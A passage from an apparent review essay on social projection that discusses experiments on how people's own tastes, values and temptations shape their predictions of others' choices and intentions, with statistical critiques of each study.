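Tarantola and colleagues compared four models, in which people's tastes affected the prior, the starting point, both or neither. They judged each model by how well it predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Response times helped to distinguish the models, because in these models only a biased starting point makes correct answers and errors differ in speed. The model with both influences did best. The model with only a biased starting point came second, so a bias in the starting point, which persists, accounted for the data better on its own than a bias in the prior, which fades.

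This persistent bias fits the description of interference, but forgetting could produce something similar. Participants were learning 20 pairs at once, in mixed order, and someone who couldn't remember what the box had shown for a pair might reasonably guess from her own taste. The researchers' main models assume that people remember and combine all the feedback perfectly, so such guesses would probably look like an effect of the starting point. But the effect of taste remained when the researchers controlled for how many trials had passed since the pair last appeared, so forgetting is less likely to explain all of it.

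### The same effect with nobody to understand

A second group of 30 people did the same task with different instructions. The researchers told them they were learning a random set of snacks, one from each pair, and didn't mention a partner. The right answers were still a pilot participant's choices.

The results were much the same. People did better when the right answer was the snack they liked, both early and late in the task, and they were quicker to choose it. The best of the four models was again the one in which taste affected both the prior and the starting point.

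These participants didn't know they had a partner, so their own tastes can't have given them insight into that person, and they can't have been projecting onto them. Tarantola and colleagues compare the effect to a Pavlovian bias, in which an animal approaches something it associates with a reward even though approaching has never earned it anything. A hungry person who picks the picture of a favourite snack may be responding in a similar way.

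So better performance with a similar partner is weak evidence of understanding unless it disappears when people do the same task without a partner. In this experiment the main part of the effect remained without a partner, though a small social part could still exist. Over the whole task, the coefficient for people's own taste was 0.56 in the social group and 0.44 in the non-social group, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. But knowledge of popular snacks could have inflated the social group's coefficient, because people's tastes overlapped with popular tastes and only that group had a reason to think about popularity.

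There is good evidence that they did think about it. When each pair first appeared, before any feedback, the social group answered more accurately and more slowly than the other group. The other group did no better than chance once the researchers accounted for participants' own tastes. A snack's popularity among the other participants helped predict first answers in both groups, but significantly more in the social group. Adding popularity to the computational model's prior clearly improved the model only for that group. Knowing that the answers came from a person seems to have prompted people to draw on what they knew about people's tastes in general.

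Self-insight is also of little help in understanding snack choices, because anyone can see why someone who likes Twix bars would choose one. It takes more understanding to see why someone who wants free evenings would turn down a promotion, and the experiment doesn't show whether Ines would have an advantage there.

### When relying on oneself pays

The trial counts show how far pure projection would have taken someone in this task. In the social group, participants shared their partner's preference on 10,830 trials and differed on 6,660, leaving out pairs for which they had bid the same amount for both snacks. Someone who ignored the feedback and always gave her own preference would have been right on

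$$\frac{10{,}830}{10{,}830+6{,}660} \approx 62\%$$

of them. All of her correct answers would have come from pairs on which she agreed with her partner, and she would have been wrong on every other pair. A researcher who compared the two kinds of pair would have seen a perfect relation between similarity and accuracy in someone who had learned nothing.

Always naming the more popular snack would have worked about equally well, giving the right answer on 372 (62.5%) of the 595 first showings where one snack was more popular. That is lower than the 69.8% average agreement among participants' bids, perhaps because the right answers came from only 11 pilot participants, who had chosen between slightly different snacks in a few cases. In the non-social group, participants' own tastes happened to match the answers only 56% of the time, while the more popular snack was right 63% of the time.

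A single showing of the box is right 80% of the time, which is better than either strategy. Someone who knew that her own taste was right 62% of the time should use it only when she has no feedback or when the box has marked both snacks equally often. Before any feedback, using her taste raises her accuracy by 12 percentage points over a coin toss. After two showings, the feedback is tied 32% of the time, so using her taste to break ties raises her overall accuracy by about 4 points. After ten showings, the gain is about 0.3 points.

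Real people make noisier choices than this, so Tarantola and colleagues tested whether their participants' habits would help or hurt. Using the preferences of all 61 people in the two experiments, they simulated each person learning every other person's choices 1,000 times. Learners given the influence of taste estimated from the non-social group were right 0.69 percentage points more often, on average, than neutral learners. Over 600 trials, that is about four extra correct answers, worth 4p.

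The best setting for the prior alone gave an advantage of 7.2 points on the first trial, but this almost disappeared once learning had levelled off. The best setting for the starting point alone gave only 1.2 points at first, but an advantage of 0.2 points remained at the end. A bias can help even someone who has already learned the answer, because a neutral learner still makes random mistakes. The bias makes mistakes tend towards the learner's own favourite, which is right more often than not, so some errors become correct answers. A learner who could act on the evidence without noise would not benefit.

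The advantage grew as the feedback became less reliable, to 1.1 points when the box was right 70% of the time and 1.8 points when it was right 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced people's preferences with random ones, so that a learner's taste was no guide to anyone else's, the neutral learners did better, though by less than they had trailed with real preferences. Among the settings the researchers tried, the participants' own setting was about the best for someone who thinks there is a 5% to 37% chance that her tastes are useless as a guide.

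This makes the bias look reasonable as a general policy, but the simulated advantage is an average over many pairs of people. Someone with common tastes will gain from the bias more often than someone with unusual tastes, but she will still be worse at reading people who differ from her. If Tom has unusual ambitions, he gains little from the fact that most of his colleagues are better off relying on themselves.

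### Beliefs about other people's generosity

Wanting a Twix is a preference, but most disputes about people's motives concern something closer to a value, such as how much they care about others. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, looked for projection of such values among 73 undergraduates, who played repeated dictator games in groups of four to eight. In each round, one player chose between two pairs of payoffs, such as 5 points for herself and 1 for the other player, or 4 points each. The other player privately predicted the choice and then saw it. Because players switched roles, the researchers could estimate both what each player wanted and what she initially expected others to want.

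Their model describes a chooser by how she values each option. Leaving out the exponents that let the terms curve, the value of an option that gives $x$ points to her and $y$ to the other player is

$$U = p\,x + q\,y - b\max(y-x,\,0) - a\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here $p$ is the weight on her own payoff, $q$ is the weight on the other player's, $b$ is her aversion to being behind and $a$ is her aversion to being ahead. The researchers fitted these weights separately to each person's choices and predictions. If people project, those who care more about others should expect others to care more too.

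Stanley and colleagues found no support in their results for the idea that observers project their preferences onto others. Across the 73 people, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.06 for the weight on one's own payoff and 0.03 for the weight on the other player's. None of the eight correlations they tested was significant, and the highest was 0.20, for the exponent on one's own payoff.

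But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of projection. A study of 73 people has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.32, or about 0.40 after a strict correction for eight tests. The 95% confidence interval for the weight on one's own payoff runs from about −0.17 to 0.29.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. When the researchers simulated choosers with known weights and fitted the model to their choices, the estimated weights on own payoff correlated with the true ones at 0.83. If the model recovers people's beliefs equally well, a true correlation of 0.40 between preference and belief would appear as $0.40 \times 0.83 \times 0.83 \approx 0.28$. A study of this size would detect a correlation of 0.28 about two times in three, or one time in three after the correction. The real figures are probably lower, because the simulated choosers had weights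 spread evenly over the whole range the model allows, while real students differed less from one another, and small differences are harder to measure.

The group averages are more informative. If people simply attributed their own preferences to others, the average belief should resemble the average preference, but for inequality it didn't. In their own choices, 68% of participants were more averse to being ahead than to being behind, yet only 42% expected others to be. They seem to have shared a view of other people that didn't match their own behaviour, which is hard to explain by pure projection. The result is compatible with a weak prior based on their own preferences, combined with a common and partly mistaken belief about what people are like.

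Predictors also overestimated the weight that choosers put on the other player's payoff, expecting 0.15 on average when the actual average was 0.05. The other player in this game is the predictor herself, who gets the points that the chooser leaves her, so she might expect generosity because she hopes for it. An observer's preferences would then distort her judgement without making her think that the other person shares them, and a correlation between what people do as choosers and what they expect as predictors wouldn't show this. But the experiment didn't test for wishful thinking, and the overestimate could equally be ordinary optimism about strangers.

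These findings don't contradict the snack experiment. Tarantola and colleagues had 18,600 answers and could compare each participant's answers on pairs where he agreed with his partner to his answers on pairs where he disagreed. Stanley and colleagues had two estimates per person for each weight and could only compare people with one another, so they might well have missed an effect the size of the one with snacks. People may also project less when they judge generosity, because they have heard so much about how selfish other people are.

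### Predicting a selfish peer and a kind one

In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021) found that people don't always predict selfish and kind targets equally well. Equal accuracy could be taken as a sign that people's expectations of others don't lean either way. In an online study, 100 people in the United Kingdom predicted 50 choices by someone they took to be an earlier participant. In each choice, this peer could take more money and give a stranger more electric shocks, or take less money and give fewer shocks. Participants saw the peer's actual choice after every prediction. In the last ten trials, those learning about an antisocial peer were right 83% of the time, compared with 73% for those learning about a prosocial one.

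One might suspect that the antisocial peer was simply more consistent, but the design rules this out. A computer generated both peers' choices. It valued the harmful option, compared with the helpful one, at

$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where $\Delta m$ is the extra money, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks, and $\kappa$ is the peer's aversion to harming the stranger. The prosocial peer had a $\kappa$ of 0.8 and would give up as much as $4 to spare the stranger one shock. The antisocial peer had a $\kappa$ of 0.2 and would give up no more than $0.25. Yu and colleagues gave both the same very low level of randomness and made the terms of one peer's choices the mirror image of the other's. An observer with no expectations either way should therefore have found them equally easy to learn.

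Similarity doesn't explain the gap well either. It could do so only if participants were much closer to the antisocial peer than to the prosocial one. In a second study, 68 people in Oxford made the same kind of choices with real money and real shocks before predicting a peer. Their average $\kappa$ was 0.44 in the group that then learned about the prosocial peer and 0.50 in the group that learned about the antisocial one. The first group was 0.36 away from its peer and the second 0.30, and this difference was not statistically significant. The gap in accuracy also shrank, to 89% against 85%, and was no longer significant. However, the researchers had excluded ten people whose preferences were more extreme than their peer's, so the study had few of the observers most useful for testing similarity.

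The remaining possible explanation is what people expected of others in general. Before their first prediction, participants in both groups rated the peer as about halfway between nasty and nice, so they weren't expecting a bad person. But they could still have expected a stranger to take the money, as the students in the dictator games largely did. That expectation would be population knowledge, or at least a popular belief, that happened to fit the peer who usually took the money.

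The prosocial result looks less impressive when compared with the crude rule of always predicting the helpful option. Given how the researchers constructed the choices, the prosocial peer should have picked that option in about 78% of all trials. If the last ten trials were typical, the rule would therefore have scored about 78%, which is better than the 73% that people in the online study achieved. Always predicting the unhelpful option would also have scored about 78% for the antisocial peer. Most people could still identify the peer's main goal. When asked to pick it, 44 of 52 said that the antisocial peer wanted to make money, and 36 of 48 said that the prosocial peer wanted to prevent shocks. Some observers can evidently name a person's goal without reliably predicting which offers that person will refuse.

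The second study also showed a problem with measuring similarity after people have learned about each other. When participants made their own choices again, those who had predicted the prosocial peer had become more averse to harm, with $\kappa$ rising from 0.44 to 0.52. Those who had predicted the antisocial peer had become less averse, with $\kappa$ falling from 0.50 to 0.41. The change in how participants weighed the peer's main concern was larger in those who were more like the peer to begin with. A researcher who measured preferences only at the end would have found observers more similar to their targets than they were at the start, and might have attributed accuracy to similarity when it came from learning. Tarantola and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring tastes beforehand.

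### How close people come to a statistical benchmark

Two consistent targets can differ in how easy they are to predict, so it would be useful to know how accurate anyone could be with the evidence observers get. *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences* (Vélez, Leong and colleagues, 2016) compared people's predictions with those of a statistical model given the same data. The researchers invented 32 films, each with a poster and a plot summary. Each film was positive or negative, historical or futuristic, and romantic or full of action. On one day, participants chose between films for themselves. On another, they watched an earlier participant's choices among 16 films and then predicted that person's choices among the other 16.

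This task is harder than the snack task because people had to work out what the person liked about the films, not just learn the answer to each pair. The 49 participants were right 57% of the time. The model estimates how much weight a person gives to each feature and applies those weights to new films. It was right 59% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the participants.

People did nearly as well as the model, but the model is a modest benchmark because it used only three features of each film. A viewer might have chosen by the look of the poster, and an observer who noticed this could have predicted better than the model. People may also have reached their 57% in other ways, such as guessing which films most students would like. They probably did learn from what they watched, though, because their predictions agreed with the model's 63% of the time, compared with the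 roughly 51% expected if the two were unrelated.

Some targets were much easier to predict than others. The human observer tended to do better with targets on which the model also did better (correlation 0.36). Accuracy rose to 77% when Vélez and colleagues labelled each film with its features and had 50 other people predict a simulated viewer who followed fixed preferences without error. The consistency of a target's choices therefore affects accuracy a good deal when researchers don't hold it constant.

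The researchers also estimated how far each observer relied on their own taste in films rather than the target's past choices. Many relied entirely on the target's choices, while a smaller group seemed to rely entirely on their own taste. For 7 of the 49 observers, a mixture of the two predicted their answers better than either alone. These differences suggest that an average level of projection may describe few observers. But the method can't distinguish the two strategies when observer and target have similar tastes, because both then lead to the same answer. Vélez and colleagues recognised this and proposed that future studies pair people with targets who choose consistently and whose preferences are unrelated to their own.

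### Assigning preferences through payoffs

Tarantola and colleagues paired people at random, so observers didn't choose partners who resembled them, but similarity still depended partly on how common an observer's tastes were. Someone who likes popular snacks will agree with more of her possible partners than someone with unusual tastes will. If people with popular tastes were also better learners, similarity would appear to help. Comparing each person's performance across pairs of snacks reduces this problem, but the right answer can still be easier to guess when it is the popular snack.

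Experimenters can assign the target's preferences more easily than the observer's. Yu and colleagues assigned preferences to their two peers, and Stanley and colleagues assigned them to four computer players, which were programmed to favour the joint total, their own payoff, beating the other player, or losing points themselves. In the second experiment, 83 people watched the players and predicted their choices. A model in which observers combined their initial beliefs with what they saw fitted these predictions far better than a model with no learning or one in which they remembered only the last choice. This is evidence against pure projection, since people clearly responded to what the players did. But assigning the target's preferences can't show how the observer's own preferences affect the predictions.

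That requires an experimenter to assign preferences to the observers as well, for example by paying them. Suppose participants choose between coloured tokens. A coin toss decides whether red or blue is worth more to Ines, and another decides which is worth more to Marta. Ines is then equally likely to share Marta's preference or not, whatever else is true of her. Li and colleagues used private tables of points in a similar way with language models.

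With tokens, neither colour is generally more popular, so observers can't rely on popularity to predict the target's choice. Paying observers a set amount for each colour also fixes what it is worth to them, so watching the target is less likely to change their own preferences. The experimenter can create neutral observers, who are otherwise hard to find, by paying some observers the same for both colours.

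Paying people more for red tokens may not make them want red the way a hungry person wants a Twix, so a small effect would be hard to interpret. To address this, some observers could spend an hour choosing tokens for real money, with difficult trade-offs between colour and other features, while others only read the payment rules. Both groups would know equally well what the target wants. Suppose the practised observers predicted a similar target better than the other group did, but had no advantage with a dissimilar target or with a machine that dispensed tokens in the same pattern. Their experience of acting on the preference would then have helped them beyond knowing what it was.

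## Experiments on judging what another person intends

In 2022, Barnby and colleagues reported that people predict similar partners more accurately and suspect them less of harmful intent. A follow-up, *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* (Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), explains the gain in accuracy by a self-based prior: people start by assuming that a partner is like them, which helps when the partner really is similar. The lower suspicion needs a separate explanation.

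### What a division of points reveals

The 2025 study used a task called the Intentions Game, in which a player chooses between two ways of dividing points with a partner. Participants first made 36 choices themselves. They then predicted 54 choices by a new partner and learned after each prediction whether it was right. An algorithm generated this partner's choices, which determined how many points the participant received. After the last prediction, participants used two sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much the partner had wanted to earn points and how much the partner had wanted to reduce the participant's points. Participants then made another 36 choices with a third partner.

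Barnby and colleagues assume that a player who gets $x$ points and leaves the other $y$ values the result at

$$U = \alpha x + \beta \max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how much she cares about her own points, and $\beta$ is how much she likes being ahead, which is negative if she dislikes it. The game uses three kinds of choice, and if $\alpha$ is positive, the formula gives an exact condition for each. The chooser's points come first in each pair.

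| Option A | Option B | The chooser takes A if |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 and 5 | $\beta < -\alpha$ |
| 10 and 10 | 10 and 5 | $\beta < 0$ |
| 10 and 5 | 8 and 1 | $\beta < \alpha$ |

A player must strongly dislike being ahead to give up 5 points for equality, and must strongly like it to give up 2 points to widen the gap. Most people are in between. Among the 53 participants without a psychiatric diagnosis, the average $\alpha$ was 18.4 and the average $\beta$ was −7.5. A player with those values would take the extra 5 points but wouldn't reduce a partner's points for no gain. On average, these participants chose equality in 2.9 of 12 choices like the one in the top row and in 9.7 of 12 choices like the one in the middle row.

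Suppose Ines is fair-minded, Tom is competitive, and each of them plays a game with Marta. In both games, Marta takes 10 points when she could have taken 5, and the other player gets 5 either way. A self-interested person would choose this for the points, and a competitive person would choose it to get ahead of the other player.

Ines starts from herself, so she gives a 60% chance that Marta is fair-minded, 30% that she is self-interested and 10% that she is competitive. Tom also starts from himself and gives 10%, 30% and 60%. If people make the choice that fits their type 90% of the time, Bayes's rule gives these beliefs:

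| What Marta has done | Ines: fair / self-interested / competitive | Tom: fair / self-interested / competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% / 30% / 10% | 10% / 30% / 60% |
| Took 10 and 5 over 5 and 5 | 14% / 64% / 21% | 1% / 33% / 66% |
| Then took 10 and 5 over 8 and 1 | 18% / 79% / 3% | 3% / 79% / 18% |
| Or instead took 8 and 1 over 10 and 5 | 5% / 24% / 71% | 0% / 5% / 95% |

After one choice, Ines thinks that Marta wanted the points, while Tom thinks that she wanted to beat him. Another choice, in which Marta can widen the gap, settles most of the disagreement. If she passes up the chance, both conclude that she is probably self-interested, and Ines was closer to the truth from the start. If she takes it, Tom was closer, and he is the one who resembles Marta as well as the one who suspected her more.

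If observers start by assuming that others are like themselves, only those who mean no harm should therefore be less suspicious of similar partners. Competitive observers should be more suspicious of them. A sample of mostly people who dislike being ahead would still show less suspicion of similar partners on average, as Barnby and colleagues reported in 2022.

### Learning about a partner who differs

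The 2025 study tested whether people start from their own preferences when predicting a partner's choices, but it didn't compare similar partners with dissimilar ones. An algorithm gave every participant a partner who would make about half the same choices (49% on average), so always predicting their own choice would have been no more accurate than chance. Participants without a diagnosis were right 77% of the time, so pure projection can't explain how they learned.

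To see where their predictions came from, Barnby and colleagues compared models that differed in whether people's own preferences shaped their initial beliefs about the partner, and whether the partner's preferences later influenced their own. The model with both influences fitted best for an estimated 59% of these participants. They seem to have started from their own preferences and then revised their beliefs about the partner, even though starting from themselves can't have helped much when the partner was so different.

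The other 50 participants had borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships and intense emotions. For an estimated 54% of them, the best-fitting model kept beliefs about self and partner separate. On average, they disliked being ahead about as much as the other group did ($\beta$ = −6.6), but they expected a partner to be almost neutral about it ($\beta$ = −0.5). They were right 73% of the time.

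Barnby and colleagues describe the two groups as equally accurate, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The group without a diagnosis got 2.4 more answers right out of 54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 fewer to 5.5 more, so it could have been as much as 10 percentage points more accurate. Even if the groups were equal, this wouldn't show that starting from oneself is useless. When a partner agrees with you half the time, relying on your own preferences works about as well as guessing at random. The strategy should work better with similar partners, but no participant in this experiment had one.

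For the same reason, the experiment adds little to the 2022 finding on accuracy. Barnby and colleagues say they replicated it, but agreement between participants and partners varied little, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Their model comparison is much better evidence for a self-based prior than for the gain in accuracy that the prior is supposed to produce.

In some tasks, people with the same diagnosis fail to keep self and other separate. In *A computational signature of self-other mergence in Borderline Personality Disorder*, 38 people with the disorder and 74 without it tracked a slowly changing quantity and also predicted what another person believed it to be. Those with the disorder tended to predict beliefs that resembled their own, and they were less selective about whose belief they updated (a difference of 0.64 standard deviations). Evidently, a person may project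 what she has just learned about the world without projecting how she feels about being ahead, so it would be a mistake to treat projection as a single trait that someone has more or less of.

### Accuracy or leniency

If people suspect similar partners of less harm, they may be reading them better or just giving them the benefit of the doubt. An average rating can't distinguish these, because both lower the suspicion of a partner who means no harm. The difference shows only when some of the partners are harmful. With invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, it might look like this:

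| Partner | Rating if harmless | Rating if harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Similar, and observers read them better | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Similar, and observers are more lenient | 20 | 50 | 30 |

In the row for better reading, observers distinguish harmful partners from harmless ones more sharply. Observers in the leniency row give everyone a lower rating but distinguish the two kinds of partner no better than before. A researcher who tested only harmless partners would get 20 in both cases.

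The Intentions Game could supply the missing data, because the researchers know the $\beta$ that generates each partner's choices. A partner with a positive $\beta$ gains from the participant's loss, which is the closest an algorithm can come to intending harm. Barnby and colleagues instead related participants' ratings of harmful intent to the distance between participant and partner. Participants whose partner differed more from them in how much they liked being ahead tended to see more harmful intent (a correlation of 0.21), but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

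Even a firm correlation would have been ambiguous, because more distant partners were usually also more competitive. The partners' $\beta$ was on average 12 points higher than the participants', which puts the typical partner at about +5, on the competitive side of zero. People who saw more harm in distant partners may simply have noticed that those partners were competitive. Barnby and colleagues suggest that participants did recognise their partners as less selfish and more competitive.

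Another of their results survived the correction: participants who began with more uncertainty about how much a partner would like being ahead later attributed more harmful intent (a correlation of 0.25). Barnby and colleagues infer that expecting others to differ from oneself may exaggerate beliefs about harm. But someone who starts out uncertain should also learn more from what she sees. Since these partners were mostly competitive, she would then correctly rate them as more harmful.

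Uncertainty might instead matter because it feels unpleasant. According to *Interpersonal trust*, people take this feeling as a reason for distrust, and they are less suspicious of similar partners because they find them easier to predict. A partner who takes 8 and leaves 1 every time would be a good test, because he is completely predictable. If predictability were enough, people should come to trust him, but it seems more likely that they would learn to expect him to treat them badly.

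Experiments on paranoia suggest what a general change in suspicion looks like. In *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, recipients gave an average harm rating of 37.7 when hurting them would cost the other player nothing and 29.6 when it would be costly, so they were evidently considering the other player's incentives. More paranoid recipients gave higher ratings in both conditions, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two increases. *Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking* found the same pattern with political opponents and partners of higher status. Participants suspected these partners more than others, and paranoid participants suspected all partners more, but paranoia did not widen the gap between these partners and the rest.

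In these studies, paranoia shifts judgments in the opposite direction to the leniency row. Paranoid people are more suspicious in general, but they respond to the situation about as much as less paranoid people do. If the same holds for similarity of preferences, paranoid people should still suspect a similar partner less than a dissimilar one. However, these experiments varied cost, status and party, which could affect suspicion in other ways.

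Asking about harm and self-interest separately is useful because people who attribute more of one don't always attribute more of the other. In *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, people who scored higher on "interpersonal awareness" attributed less harmful intent but more self-interest to the dictators, after accounting for paranoia. If the researchers had asked only how badly the dictator had behaved, the two effects might have cancelled out.

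### Naming an intention with a known answer

Ratings of harm are hard to score, but in some tasks the observer names an intention and the researcher knows the right answer. *Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System* used photographs of a forearm reaching for one of six everyday objects, such as a bottle of water. The actor intended to use the object personally, offer it to somebody, or use it with another object, for example to fill a glass. The 24 participants, who had been with their partners for an average of 28 months, pressed one of three keys to identify the intention. The arm in each photograph belonged to their partner, a stranger or themselves.

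Participants were right 91.15% of the time for their partner, 89.81% for themselves and 88.60% for the stranger. Each participant saw 72 sequences per actor, so the gap between partner and stranger is fewer than two correct answers. Accuracy was only just significantly higher for the familiar actors (partner and self combined) than for the stranger ($p = 0.048$), and participants were no faster with one actor than another.

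Preferences played no part in this, because the actors posed for photographs of every intention with every object, whatever their own tastes. If shared preferences had mattered, people should have done best with their own arm, but they did no better with it than with their partner's. If the small advantage is real, it probably comes from familiarity with how someone moves. Participants who felt closer to their partners tended to show a larger advantage, but the correlation of 0.34 was not significant.

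The task may not require much inference. People saw, in quick succession, pictures of the hand reaching, the hand grasping and the completed action. The last picture appeared half a second after the grasp, and people had two seconds from the grasp to respond. They took about 1.25 seconds on average. If the researchers also measured response times from the grasp, most answers came well after the picture that showed the intention.

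An experiment could vary choosers' preferences and still have a known right answer. Suppose some choosers earn money for each point they win, and others for each point by which they beat the other player. Both will take 10 points for themselves and 5 for the other player over 5 each, so an observer can predict that choice without knowing the chooser's goal. The payment scheme determines the right answer about that goal. Each observer would first play under one of the two schemes, then judge equal numbers of choosers from both.

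The pattern of errors would distinguish self-insight from a pull towards one's own goal. Suppose observers who have played under neither scheme are right 70% of the time. If observers who have played to win are right about 80% of the choosers who share their goal and 60% of those who don't, their average is still 70%, and they have only named their own goal more often. If they are right about 80% and 70%, they judge similar choosers better and the others no worse, as would be expected from self-insight. Scores of 70% and 60% would suggest that their own goal made them worse at judging people who didn't share it, provided the errors persisted after they had seen more choices.

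### Guessing the views of people who disagree

People are also worse at guessing the opinions of those who disagree with them, and they don't seem to know how much worse. Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025), in *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, told 142 Americans how an earlier survey respondent had answered one question about social or political attitudes. The participants then predicted that person's answer to a related question. In one item, they learned that someone strongly disagreed that their own gender was superior, and predicted what that person thought about preventing prejudice in hiring. Payne and colleagues counted a respondent as in-group if the participant had given roughly the same answer to the first question, and otherwise as out-group.

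Participants chose exactly the right answer out of five for 44.5% of in-group respondents and 38.3% of out-group respondents. Random guessing would give 20%. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 73 for the in-group to 71 for the out-group. Confidence was also less closely related to accuracy for the out-group. The average correlation between the two, after a standard transformation, was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for the in-group.

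This experiment tested judgments of opinions rather than intentions, but it comes closer than most to comparing similar and dissimilar observers of the same people. A respondent who was in-group for one participant was out-group for another, depending on what the participant believed. However, the analysis adjusted for differences between participants but not between respondents. If a respondent agrees with an opening statement that nearly everyone agrees with, and the related question is easy, that respondent will be in-group for most participants and will raise the in-group score even if similarity makes no difference.

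Projection could also produce the gap. The researchers had chosen pairs of questions whose answers were correlated, at 0.34 on average. People who agree about the opening question are therefore more likely to agree about the related one, so a participant who always gave her own opinion would do better with the in-group. Payne and colleagues asked participants for their own views on the opening questions only, so it is impossible to check how many predictions repeated the participant's own view. The respondents also held the most common combination of answers in the original survey, so knowing what most people think would have helped participants a great deal. People who share the common view may also know better how common it is.

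Payne and colleagues then tested whether feedback helps. They told half the participants that eight of their answers were wrong and gave them the correct ones. This made them less confident about other respondents but no more accurate. Eight corrections may have been too few to learn from. There may also have been little to learn, because knowing one opponent's opinions doesn't help much in predicting the next one's.

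In a further experiment, 90 people learned whether each of their 40 predictions was right and could change the wrong ones. Their accuracy rose for both groups by similar amounts. Some of this is automatic, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong has only four left to choose from. Payne and colleagues give the example of a person who was right 45% of the time at first. By keeping those answers and guessing at random on the rest, she would reach

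$$0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.25 \approx 59\%$$

Participants' second guesses were better than random for both groups, but that doesn't necessarily show any new insight. Someone who wrongly predicted "slightly agree" will sensibly try "strongly agree" before "strongly disagree".

After the feedback, people's confidence tracked their accuracy equally well for the two groups. But they had just been told which of their original answers were correct, so they could be certain of those. Payne and colleagues acknowledge that memory of the feedback may have contributed to this result. The experiment does show that people will revise their beliefs about an individual opponent when they learn that they were wrong, though they rarely get such clear feedback outside the laboratory.

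### Projecting a temptation

The experiments so far compare people's judgements of others with their own choices or stated opinions, but people may also draw on what they were tempted to do. Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, asked students to choose one of three objects, such as two green apples and a red one, knowing that another person would choose after them. They counted taking the red apple as selfish, because it left the other person no choice of colour, and taking a green one as mindful.

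The 77 students in the first study made the selfish choice 59.4% of the time and predicted that others would make it 63.6% of the time. In a second study, 121 students also rated how torn they had felt, on a scale from 1 to 9, and estimated what percentage of people would choose as they had. They felt more torn after mindful choices (3.2) than after selfish ones (2.5). For each extra point of conflict, their estimate fell by about 3 percentage points. Simão and Mata conclude that people project their selfish impulses. Someone who badly wants the red apple but leaves it assumes that others will take it.

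That could plausibly explain how a kind person can be cynical about everyone else, but the effect is small. The extra conflict that went with mindful choices lowered the students' estimates by only about 1.7 percentage points. The analysis also used a single slope for both kinds of choice, which implies that a student who felt guilty about taking the red apple would expect more people to be considerate than one who took it without hesitation. So the students may have been projecting their indecision rather than selfishness in particular. This would make sense if they treated their own choice as a sample of one, as Dawes suggested, because a choice that nearly went the other way is weaker evidence of what most people will do.

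It is also unclear whether the students were too cynical. The first group predicted that other people would choose selfishly 63.6% of the time, and the second group did so 63.8% of the time. Taking the red apple counts as selfish because it limits the next person's options, whatever the reason for taking it. Someone who likes red apples may take one without thinking about the next person, and so without intending to limit anybody's options.

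However, if people do project their temptations, researchers who measure similarity by comparing choices can miss an important difference. Ines and Marta might both leave the red apple, Ines without hesitating and Marta with regret. The researchers would count them as identical, but Marta would be quicker to suspect the next person of wanting the apple.

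## Experiments on when people use themselves as a guide

People use themselves as a guide to only some other people. Ines would probably draw on her own feelings to explain why Marta refused a promotion, but on something else to explain why a film star turned down a part. Psychologists have studied what makes people switch between the two approaches, and how people use their own feelings when they do consult them.

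### Projection for some people, stereotypes for others

Daniel Ames proposed in 2004 that people both project and stereotype. In his account, the more similar to themselves people think a group is in general, the more they attribute their own preferences to its members and the less they rely on their beliefs about people of that kind. Because this sense of similarity is general, it can mislead. Ines might feel similar to Marta because they grew up in the same town, and then assume that Marta shares her love of free evenings, even though a shared hometown is no evidence of that.

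Ames reported three studies, covering groups that people belonged to and groups they didn't. Overall, people who saw more similarity between themselves and a group projected more and stereotyped less. Part of his evidence came from existing differences in how similar people felt to a group, which is ambiguous by itself because projecting onto a group also leads people to believe that its members resemble them. But Ames also manipulated how similar people thought they were to a group.

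People who seem similar are often also familiar and likeable, so it isn't obvious that similarity is what leads people to use themselves as a guide. Sened and colleagues therefore measured all three in the studies that linked self-knowledge to similarity and liking. The targets were celebrities in two studies, invented people in another and real acquaintances in the last. To see which source people had used, the researchers compared each judgement with the answer each source would have led to. Suppose Ines rates her own love of hiking at 8, thinks a typical accountant's is 3, and has picked up hints that Marta's is 5. If she guesses 7 for Marta, she has probably relied mostly on herself.

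Their findings on stereotypes only partly fit Ames's proposal. People used stereotypes more when they felt less similar to the target, as he predicted. But when they liked the target more, they used both stereotypes and self-knowledge more. If projection and stereotyping were strict alternatives, anything that increased one should have reduced the other.

The comparison also works less well when the two sources agree. If Ines rates her own love of hiking an 8 and knows that Marta's is also an 8, her guess of 8 for Marta could come from either fact. Researchers can separate the two more easily with invented targets, because they decide what participants learn. Participants rated how similar they felt to the target, so some may have felt similar because they had already attributed their own preferences to that person.

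### Starting from oneself and correcting

Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that people estimate another person's view by starting with their own and adjusting it in small steps. They stop at the first answer that seems plausible for the other person, so their estimate tends to stay too close to their own view.

In the first of five studies, 70 students listened to messages that a man had left on a friend's answering machine. In one, he praised a comedian. Some students had read that he loved the show, and others that he hated it, which made the same words sound sarcastic. One group judged what he meant, and another judged how the friend, who knew nothing about his evening, would take the message. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), the background information moved judgements of what he meant by 1.13 points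 and judgements of how the friend would take it by 0.61 points. It should not have moved the second set at all, because the friend would hear the same recording either way. Students corrected for what the friend didn't know, but by less than half of what was needed.

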